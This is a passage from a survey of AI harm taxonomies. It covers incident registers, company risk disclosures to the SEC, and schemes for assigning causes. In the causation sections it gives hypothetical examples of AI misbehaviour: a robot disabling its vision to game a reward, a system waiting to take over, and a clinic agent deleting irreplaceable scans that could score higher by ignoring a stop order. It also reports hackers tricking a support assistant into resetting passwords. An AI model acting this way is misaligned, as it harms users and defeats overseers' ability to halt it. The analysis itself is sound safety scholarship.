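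The volunteers tested their definitions in nine rounds, making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, comparing the results and rewriting the definitions they had disagreed on. They also marked each harm as actual if the reports stated that it had happened, or potential if the reports suggested that it was reasonably likely. This is a good way to find vague categories, but all the testers belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, a weakness that Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge.

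Lists built from incidents also depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify the negative effects described in 31,252 English-language articles about AI from outlets in six countries. Right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. Indian and Israeli outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental risks substantially less than outlets in the other four countries did. Problems such as overreliance on AI systems got comparatively little attention overall. A harm may therefore appear rarely in an incident register partly because it makes a poor news story.

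The compilers of the MIT AI Risk Repository extract every risk from existing frameworks and sort them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". They did this because the existing vocabulary was inconsistent. "Privacy", for instance, might mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not watch its citizens. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, covered 43 frameworks, and three later updates added 31 more. This brings the fourth version, from December 2025, to the 74 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues describe.

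*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents another long list, HARM66+, divided into 11 categories. Five concern things outside the individual, such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies, and six concern individual people. To show that the choice of categories was not arbitrary, Khan and Prithula rated how strongly each of 11 ethical theories, from utilitarianism to existentialist ethics, would object to each category. They report a statistically significant consensus for every category, but the test only checks whether the average rating differs from neutral, and none of the ratings they assigned was neutral.

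Khan and Prithula also tested whether removing each category in turn would make some morally important harm impossible to express, and concluded that every category was needed. They may be right, but the entries within the categories overlap much more than they should in a list "designed for mutual exclusiveness". Fraud is listed as both a corporate and a personal harm, and political oppression also appears twice.

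In *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out five dimensions of possible harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each dimension, the company also considers factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it is reversible.

| List | Made from | Size | Harm beyond people and their institutions |
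|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Literature from several disciplines and expert judgement | 21 risks in 6 areas | Environment |
| Shelby and colleagues | 172 papers and frameworks | 5 types | Environment |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Over 1,500 recorded incidents, earlier lists and human rights charters | 9 types, 69 specific harms | Environment |
| Slattery and colleagues | 74 earlier frameworks | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Environment, AI systems |
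| Khan and Prithula | Earlier literature, checked against 11 ethical theories | 11 categories, over 66 harms | Animals, plants, ecosystems, outer space |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The company's own policy work | 5 dimensions | None among the five |

Nearly all the lists include injury, mental suffering, lost money, unfair treatment and damage to public life, though the names vary. The lists differ in length mostly because some divide the same harms more finely than others. HARM66+, for example, has separate entries for the loss of medical, social and financial privacy.

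### Causes and effects in one list

Several of these lists mix harms with the things that lead to them. The 24 subdomains on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page include environmental harm, but also "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics", which are causes of harm. They also include "lack of transparency or interpretability" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and a system can have both of these properties without anyone being hurt.

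Slattery and colleagues present the 24 subdomains as a classification by effect, and use a second classification for causes, such as whether a human or an AI system brought the risk about. But Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) rightly object in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that the two are "not cleanly separated by cause and effect", citing the domain of AI failures and limitations as an example.

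Counts of incidents by MIT subdomain mix causes of harm with injuries, so they cannot show which injuries are the most common. In April 2026, for example, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts and took over accounts belonging to public figures and brands. Allmendinger and colleagues, who use the subdomains to classify incidents, put this one under security vulnerabilities and attacks, which describes how the harm came about. They had to use a separate label to record that the victims lost control of their accounts and some of their reputation. A coder who started from those losses might have classified the same incident as fraud.

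Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their paper to help people who draft technical standards for general-purpose AI, and they distinguish harms from risk sources. They define a harm as a negative event or social development that entails damage or loss to people, property or the environment, and a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. Risk sources come before harms in the chain of causes. The researchers classify harms under one scheme and risk sources under another, which sorts the sources by intent, stage of development and several other dimensions.

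The scheme for harms has two halves. Direct harms result from what an AI system outputs or does, and the paper divides them into four groups:

- failures in other systems that the AI system is connected to, such as financial markets or power grids
- content that is harmful in itself, such as encouragement to self-harm
- wider harms to society, such as the spread of misinformation
- violations of laws and rights, such as discrimination

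Negative externalities, the other half, come from making and running the technology. They include the exploitation of workers who produce the hardware and the environmental damage from generating the electricity. A definition that covered only the effects of a system's outputs would leave out these harms, although they may be as real as those in the first half.

Even this list is not fully consistent with its own rule. It has entries for cyberattacks, deepfakes and deception, which are ways of doing harm. A deepfake that nobody sees has harmed no one. The AIAAIC volunteers also deliberately left out causes, yet they define harm to human rights as the "use or misuse of a technology system" in a way that compromises rights, which describes conduct and not its result. HARM66+ contains an entry called "AI and Automation Harm", a label too broad to be much help in a list of harms done by AI.

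Part of the reason is that everyday language names many harms after the act that caused them. "Fraud" means both what the swindler did and what the victim suffered. One can usually separate the two by asking what the affected party has lost, such as money in the case of fraud or a fair hearing in the case of discrimination. If the question has no answer, the entry is probably a risk source.

How much the muddle matters depends on what the list is for. Gipiškis and colleagues think completeness is more important than organisation, which is reasonable for an engineer using the list to check for overlooked dangers. Checking the same danger twice wastes an afternoon, but missing one may have much worse consequences. The muddle matters more to legislators, who should at least know that a law treating opacity as a harm would condemn an opaque system that has never hurt anyone.

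### People, groups and society

Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage "to third-parties". Taken literally, this would exclude a chatbot's own users, such as the student whom Gemini told to die. They can't have meant to exclude users, since their list of harms includes physical and psychological harm to individuals.

Individuals are the simplest case, and organisations come next, because a company or newspaper can lose money and reputation much as a person can. Harms to groups are harder to identify because they may not show up when each person is considered separately. Shelby and colleagues cite research on recruitment systems that could steer Black candidates towards Black-owned businesses and white candidates towards white-owned ones. Each candidate might get a good job and be no worse off individually, but the system would still have segregated the workforce.

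In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals, groups and society. Harm to society sets back an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. For example, independent Turkish news outlets lost readers and income after Google changed its search algorithms, which is a harm to organisations. If the country's press becomes less free as a result, people who never read those outlets are harmed too, and compensating the outlets would not undo that harm.

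Smuha argues that legal systems built around individual complaints deal badly with societal harm. A person may not know it has happened, may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, or may not mind. Smuha proposes borrowing from environmental law, where public authorities can act without waiting for an injured individual to complain.

Listing harms to individuals and harms to society separately can count the same loss twice. If a thousand people lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud, the harm to "society" may be just the sum of those losses. It makes sense to count a separate societal harm only if something else has been damaged, such as the trust that lets people do business by telephone. Because almost anything can be said to weaken trust, anyone who claims such a harm should say how it could be detected.

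### Nature, animals and AI systems

Most of the lists include environmental damage, but few include harm to animals. A poultry company might use an AI system to work out how many hens it can crowd into a shed before it starts to lose money. The company would earn more, customers would pay less for eggs, and the hens would have worse lives. The system does no harm according to any list that counts only effects on people and ecosystems, so such a list is mistaken if the suffering of hens matters at all.

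Khan and Prithula would cover this case. They list both harms and the entities that can suffer them, in seven classes. These entities include individuals, living and dead, as well as groups, institutions, animals, plants, ecosystems, infrastructure, and abstractions such as justice, shared methods of finding the truth, and languages. The list also includes "artificial" and extraterrestrial lifeforms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also mentions non-human welfare.

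Such a list mixes things that have interests with things that can be damaged but have none. A bridge has no interests, so its collapse harms the people who needed to cross it. An animal that can feel pain has interests of its own. Forests and rivers are disputed, because environmental ethics gives them value in themselves while other theories count only their value to people and animals. A definition of harm would be clearer if it first identified who or what has interests, and then treated damage to everything else as a way of affecting those interests.

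Whether AI systems have interests is even more disputed. The MIT repository has a subdomain for "AI welfare and rights", which concerns the treatment of "potentially sentient AI entities". It differs from the other 23 subdomains because the AI system would be the victim.

Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November 2026. The ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, there is no victim. He has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants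 to protect its AI's feelings...* (December 2026), because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This objection concerns human safety and would still need an answer if he turned out to be wrong about consciousness and suffering.

### What companies tell investors

US disclosure rules define relevant harm by its effect on investors. Companies must describe "material" risks in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and harm to anyone else counts as material only if it is likely to hurt the company too. The share of large firms in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether the filings covered the harms that AI systems had actually caused.

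They took incidents from three public registers, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor of news reports. After removing duplicates and reports in which no harm had occurred, they had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. Two language models labelled the incidents and every passage about AI in the filings, using the 24 MIT subdomains as risk types. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages.

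Most of the incidents dropped out at the next step. No company registered with the SEC was involved in 6,771 of them, and for another 329 there was no suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next regular filing. (A report of the incident itself in a filing about current events also counted as disclosure afterwards.)

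| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Disclosed neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

So half of the incidents belonged to a risk type that the company left out both times. This share varied greatly with the kind of harm. It was 67% for system failures and 2% (4 of 169 incidents) for what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power. It also varied with who was harmed, from 41% for incidents that harmed individuals or organisations to 53% for groups and 78% for society.

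When companies disclosed a risk, they often described themselves as the victim. In the relevant passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the MIT domain of AI failures and limitations, companies named only themselves as harmed, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its text in a way that referred to the incident's product, technology or harm, and companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases.

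Chance matches do not fully explain the gap between system failures and social system harms, although companies that disclose many risk types would match more incidents by luck. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times, gave the rates of earlier disclosure expected by chance, which were 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms. The actual rates were 62% and 1%. The gap was nearly as wide among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, so it does not come from comparing different kinds of companies.

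The choice of taxonomy matters more. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories, and got these shares of incidents whose risk the companies had left out:

| Categories used for matching | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

When harms are divided into only seven domains, a filing that warns of inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about the information ecosystem, because both come under "misinformation". The 98% figure therefore depends on how finely the harms are divided. The finer division seems fairer, since a wrong answer from a chatbot and the decline of a country's independent press are different risks. The more important finding is that companies leave out social system harms more often than system failures at every level of detail.

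The study counts even general warnings as disclosure. For example, it treats Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up in long conversations, as it later did. In a check of 94 incidents whose risk the companies had disclosed both before and after the incident, nearly half of the matching passages were this general. The 50% of incidents with a disclosed risk type is therefore best read as an upper limit.

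There are other reasons for caution. The registers depend on the press, so they share the biases that Allaham and colleagues describe, and they over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. Firms that were private during the study do not appear, although OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Language models produced most of the labels. An omission also does not necessarily break the law, because materiality depends on the size of the whole company, and one misleading picture in Google's search results is too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

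Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by who can cost the company money. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, but hardly anyone can sue over the state of public debate. Fraud seems to support this explanation. Companies omitted the risk in 42% of fraud incidents, though one might expect fraud to worry investors. In most of these, someone else had misused the company's system, as in deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

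This explanation is probably incomplete. Companies left out the risk behind 85% of incidents of representational harm before 2024 and only 3% after that, and it is hard to believe that victims' ability to sue improved so suddenly. Disclosure of many risk types rose together after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies seldom began to disclose a risk because of an incident of their own. Much of the increase may reflect wider public discussion of AI. However, companies still rarely disclosed the risks behind social system harms, leaving them out for 99% of incidents before 2024 and 96% since. The researchers could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot rule out that some of these harms were expensive and went undisclosed.

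The SEC's rules are meant to protect investors, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to protect others, such as Turkish newspapers. But it would be a mistake to use companies' SEC filings as a record of the harm that AI does. Under an investor's definition, whether an event counts as harm depends as much on liability law as on what happened to anyone. For example, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses of AI. When a legislature prohibits another practice, it can become a material risk for the companies that engage in it, even though the harm to the people affected hasn't changed.

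Some European rules require companies to report their effects on other people as well as on their own finances, an approach called double materiality. In principle, these reports would cover effects on the Turkish outlets and the public that relied on them. But none of the ten topics in the European reporting standards specifically addresses AI, and a company that follows the standards would still have to decide which effects on society are worth reporting.

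## Who or what is held to cause the harm?

The office manager of a clinic tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to clean up the shared drive because it is almost full. The agent deletes thousands of old scans, some of them the only copies. Doctors then have to delay a patient's cancer treatment because they can't compare her new scan with the earlier ones.

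At least four parties contributed to this hypothetical accident. One company developed the model and trained it to finish tasks. An IT firm deployed it as an agent and let it delete files without asking. The manager gave a vague instruction, and the system chose which files to delete. Since 2015, researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying AI risks by cause, and these differ in which of the parties they would identify. The older schemes are mainly of historical interest, though current ones borrow a good deal from them.

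### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how an AI system comes to be dangerous. He sorted the answers by four kinds of cause and two stages, which gives eight pathways. These are some of his examples:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone builds a robot soldier or a cyber weapon | A hacker reverses the system's goal |
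| By mistake | Designers leave a bug or choose the wrong goal | The system mishears a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Environment | Someone runs an AI program found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a bit in the computer's memory |
| Independently | A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals | A system behaves well for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy's table covers programmers, saboteurs, hackers, users and the system itself. It has no separate category for the organisation that deploys a system, or for commercial pressure on the people who make one. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems fit several pathways, and lists each under the one he thinks most likely.

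He considers deliberately malevolent design the most dangerous pathway because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. This shows that the worst deliberate system would be at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but whether deliberate design is the greater risk also depends on how many people try it and how many succeed.

Malevolent designs can also be hard to identify. Yampolskiy observes that a system built to enforce one society's laws may look malevolent to another, and that someone has to distinguish malevolent AI from a weapon that is merely more effective.

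Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create malevolent AI. They range from militaries, governments and corporations to doomsday cults, and include AI safety researchers who want to protect their funding. One entry covers people who ignore precautions to prove that AI is safe, which is reckless rather than malicious.

Pistono and Yampolskiy also say that designers with no bad intentions can produce a malevolent system, for instance by connecting it to the internet before testing it or by giving it goals without checking for side effects. A system that is neutral towards human needs could do great harm too. In this usage, "malevolent" describes what a system does regardless of anyone's intent, so the word no longer distinguishes an attack from a mistake.

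### Accidents and attacks

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concentrated on accidents, which they define as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. The standard of comparison is what the designer had in mind. They describe an imaginary office-cleaning robot that can go wrong in three ways:

- Its objective is wrong. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that is in the way. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
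- Its objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- Its objective is right but its learning goes wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use habits from the office in a factory where they are dangerous.

A designer can easily penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but could hardly list everything else in the building that it shouldn't damage. Penalising all change doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That baseline is hard to choose, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

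This definition of an accident covers the designer and the system. It leaves out people who want to do harm, as well as harm that the designer foresaw and accepted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticise the assumption that designers mean well. One of their examples is Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. The company wanted better recommendations, so comparing the outcome with that objective would not reveal the harm.

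Raji and Dobbe also found that investigators of real failures seldom blame the technology alone. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot in Florida failed to tell the white side of a lorry from the sky and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver could have overridden the system but was not prepared to act, and the investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause. They also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention, which suggests that the driver's inattention was partly a design problem.

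*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) deals with deliberate harm. It defines malicious use loosely, as anything people do to undermine the security of a person, a group or a society. This includes criminals automating hacking, attackers putting weapons on consumer drones, and governments using AI for surveillance and repression. The attacker may use an AI system or break into someone else's.

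*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* excludes accidents, mass unemployment, and competition that leads developers to neglect safety, although it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". It therefore attributes the harms it covers only to people or organisations with hostile aims. Yet many of its recommendations are addressed to AI researchers, who should consider how others might misuse their work and warn the people concerned. Researchers are thus given a duty to prevent harms even though they are not treated as the main cause.

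### Negligence and structure

Accident and misuse became the usual categories of AI risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to describe only the last step in a chain of causes. Their example was the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations then showed that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit. As more facts came out, the explanation shifted from the software to the engineers and then to the company's incentives.

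Raji and Dobbe add that the safety driver was looking at her phone. Managers could check drivers' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so", and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call causes of this kind structural, meaning that changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War in this way, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it made nuclear submarines easier to track. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

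The Uber crash fits this description less well than the railways do. If the engineers had left the brake on, the woman would probably have lived. The pressure on them helps explain their decision and suggests that other engineers might have made it too, but it doesn't remove their part in her death. A later commentary, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. It also warns that the category will have vague boundaries if it is defined as risks for which structural causes are especially important.

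Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed it between accident and misuse, since nobody intends the harm but somebody should have prevented it. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone. People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" did suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If others interpret it the same way, a company with a faulty product has a good reason to prefer that term.

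### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified risks to society by asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. They thought that Yampolskiy's pathways wrongly assumed a single intention among a system's creators. If many systems with different purposes interact, there may be no such intention. Their own decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use, has six outcomes:

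1. Diffusion of responsibility, where no single institution is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took over $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes.
2. Effects bigger than the creators expected. A chatbot might advise people to get away from stress, become hugely popular, and lead whole groups of friends to leave their jobs.
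3. Effects worse than they expected. An email assistant that learns from how often people accept its suggestions might find that making them anxious works best.
4. Wilful indifference, where a company carries on with a profitable product although its own employees have warned of harm.
5. Use as a weapon by criminals.
6. Use as a weapon by states.

The fourth type covers some of the negligence that the division into accidents and misuse leaves out. But a firm that never looked for a problem would fall under the second or third type, along with firms that looked carefully and missed it.

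Critch and Russell designed the tree to cover every possible case, though they point out that this alone doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The scheme has two limits as a basis for a general definition of harmful AI. First, it concerns damage to whole societies, so it excludes a single death on an Arizona road. Second, types two to six depend on what the technology's creators intended, which leaves no clear place for a company that deploys someone else's model.

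The MIT AI Risk Repository lists harms and also classifies risks by cause. Slattery and colleagues developed this classification by revising Yampolskiy's pathways over three rounds. For each entry in their database, they recorded whether its source presented the risk as caused by humans or by AI, as intentional or unintentional, and as arising before or after deployment. They could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries.

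They attributed 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each, and 62% of the risks arose after deployment and 13% before. The rest were mixed or unclear. The most common combinations were a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system (18%) and a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally (14%).

These figures describe what people have written about and don't show how often each cause operates. The "human" category also covers people with very different roles, such as a developer who chooses poor training data and a user who commits fraud. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. But a technical standard works only if some organisation has to meet it, so a regulator would still need to decide which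 organisation. Slattery and colleagues also say that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the interaction of the two.

Their definition of intent also covers more than malice. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a company that foresees an injury and proceeds anyway could count as causing it intentionally, and so could an AI system.

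*Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, uses a cruder version of the same scheme. It names "the AI System" as the responsible entity when a failure comes from the system's design, and the end user when a person does harm on purpose. It leaves out the developer and the deployer, although an AI system can't pay compensation or recall a faulty product.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

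The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a simpler scheme. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Malfunctions: AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. These range from invented facts and faulty code to a loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.
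- Systemic risks: harm comes from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, for example through lost jobs or weaker critical thinking. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The categories closely resemble the older ones of misuse, accident and structure. Bengio and colleagues say their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and the report contains examples of both problems. It discusses manipulation under malicious use, but that discussion also mentions people becoming dependent on AI, which can happen without anyone intending it. Overreliance also appears under systemic risks.

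Harmful business decisions are harder to classify. Suppose the AI companion discussed earlier sends a lonely man reproachful messages whenever he sees his friends because its makers chose this behaviour to keep him using the product. The companion is working as designed, so it has not malfunctioned. "Misuse" doesn't quite fit either, because its makers want his attention, not his unhappiness. Nor is the harm systemic, since it affects one man. A law with only these three categories could fail to cover this harm, unless it defined misuse to include harm that a company knowingly accepts.

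### Harm without malice

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a malfunctioning system can be seriously dangerous without any ill will of its own. They are mainly concerned with extinction and other permanent catastrophes, but their reasoning about malice applies just as well in clinical settings.

Suppose the clinic's agent has three plans and scores each by gigabytes freed minus minutes taken.

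| Plan | Space freed | Time | Score | Acceptable to the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 40 GB | 1 minute | 39 | Yes |
| Move old scans to an archive | 900 GB | 180 minutes | 720 | Yes |
| Delete old scans | 900 GB | 2 minutes | 898 | No |

Deleting the scans scores best because the score leaves out their medical value. The agent needs no anger or wish to hurt anyone, and it needn't be conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki express this kind of defect as:

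arg max G<sub>S</sub>(π) ⊄ Π<sub>H</sub>

Here π is a plan, G<sub>S</sub> is the score the system is set to maximise, and Π<sub>H</sub> is the set of plans that people would accept. The formula means that at least one of the highest-scoring plans is unacceptable. A score can differ from what people value without meeting this condition. For example, a score that was double the value people placed on each plan would rank the plans in the same order as people do.

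The defect also doesn't guarantee harm. If the agent needed a doctor's approval to delete scans and didn't get it, its best remaining plan would be to move them to the archive.

The same reasoning shows why a system might resist being switched off. Suppose the manager notices the problem after one minute, when the agent has deleted half the scans, and orders it to stop. Stopping would leave it with a score of 450 − 1 = 449, while finishing would give it 898. If the agent could ignore the order, it would score higher by doing so, unless the score gave enough weight to obeying such orders.

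Greater access can be useful to a system for a similar reason. Adding options never lowers the best score the system can achieve, as long as the old options remain and the new ones have no drawbacks. Real access usually has drawbacks, though, and a system may use it badly.

All of this concerns an ideal agent that always picks the highest score. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a trained model may behave differently. Training a model with rewards does not establish that it tries to maximise reward when people use it. Showing that a particular system will behave dangerously requires evidence about its policy (how it chooses actions), capabilities, opportunities and safeguards.

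Much of this evidence about the clinic's agent would be easy to get. Testers could give it copies of full drives and count how often it deletes irreplaceable files. They could also check whether it can tell a scan from a temporary file, which permissions it has, and whether anyone could restore what it deletes.

A claim about extinction must also explain how the behaviour would do damage on that scale, why every relevant barrier would fail, and why people could not survive or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely this is. Their argument refutes the idea that AI is safe because machines have no reason to hate anyone, but it is not evidence that any existing system is dangerous.

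### Who answers for the deleted scans?

Most of these schemes sort causes and do not assign blame. Still, each directs attention to some of the people involved and away from others. Applied to the clinic, they give roughly these results:

| Scheme | What happened | Who or what stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | A mistake, before or after deployment | The developer for poor design, or the user for a careless command |
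| Pistono and Yampolskiy | An unchecked goal, without malicious design | Whoever designed the agent |
| Amodei and colleagues | An accident, through a harmful side effect | The designer |
| Brundage and colleagues | Outside the scheme, as nobody meant harm | Nobody |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident that may have structural causes | The developer and deployer, and the pressures on them |
| Critch and Russell | Too small to count, but "worse than expected" if it happened across a whole country | The technology's creators |
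| Slattery and colleagues | Depends on how the source describes it | The system, or an unspecified human |
| *Astra* | A design failure | The system |
| Bengio and colleagues | A malfunction | The system |

The IT firm is easy to overlook in most of these schemes, although it gave the agent permission to delete files. This is partly because the idea of a single designer is out of date. The cleaning robot of 2016 had a designer who wrote down its objective, but the clinic's agent gets its aims from the developer's training, the IT firm's standing instructions and the manager's request, so no one person's intentions determine whether the result was an accident.

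The wording of a report can also change the classification. Under the MIT scheme, the cause is an AI system if the report reads "the agent deleted the scans", but a human if it reads "the manager gave a careless instruction" or "the IT firm gave the agent too much access", even though all three statements are true. Sienicki and Sienicki handle this better by allowing AI-driven, AI-enabled and organisational causes to overlap. They add that dividing responsibility among several parties can improve safety if each knows its role and has the power to step in. At the clinic, the manager could assume that the agent would ask before deleting anything important, while the IT firm could assume that she would give clear instructions.

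The answer also depends on what people knew or wanted. Suppose the IT firm had already heard of the same failure at two other clinics and kept selling the agent unchanged. The case would probably still count as a malfunction in Bengio and colleagues' categories, but most people would now blame the firm. Or suppose the manager wanted to destroy evidence of a missed diagnosis and worded the instruction vaguely as cover. The case would then be malicious use, and the manager's intent could decide the outcome under a law that depends on intent, such as Texas's. In every version, the agent does the same thing and the patient loses the same scans, which would have survived in a backup that neither the agent nor the manager could erase.

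## How do incident registers decide that an AI system did harm?

If a newspaper reported on the scans that the clinic's agent deleted, the story might end up in a public register of AI incidents. Its editors work after the event, usually from press reports alone. They have to decide whether anyone suffered harm and whether the AI system contributed enough to it. A regulator who receives an accident report from a company faces the same two questions.

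The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by October 2025. Anyone can submit a report. The number of entries is not the number of harms, because one entry may cover a single death and another a newspaper feature that combines several cases.

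### Four elements of an AI harm

Researchers at CSET spent a year coding about 100 of the database's incidents and built a definition from what they learned. As Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, an AI harm has four elements, all of which must be present:

- an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment
- a harm to that entity, or a reasonable probability of one
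- an AI system
- a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour

CSET calls actual harm a "harm event" and potential harm a "harm issue". Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it drives through the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, a harm issue in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the injury. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone later.

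Hoffmann and Frase distinguish tangible from intangible harm. Outsiders can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or a lost income. An intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation, has no material form, though its consequences may be visible. The Dutch Tax Authority's risk-prediction system caused both kinds. It wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Families who lost their benefits and fell into debt suffered a tangible harm. Immigrant families also suffered an intangible one, because the system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk.

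The separation is useful because people agree much more about tangible harms, such as a broken arm, than about intangible ones. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to show the match. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

An AI system is directly linked to a harm if the harm would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if the system was not the only cause. Philosophers use the same counterfactual comparison to say whether someone is worse off, but here it is used to identify a cause. In 2017 a driverless train hit a wall in Delhi because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. CSET doesn't count the crash as an AI harm because the train's AI played no part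 in it. It does count deepfake pornography, although the software may work perfectly and a person chooses the victim.

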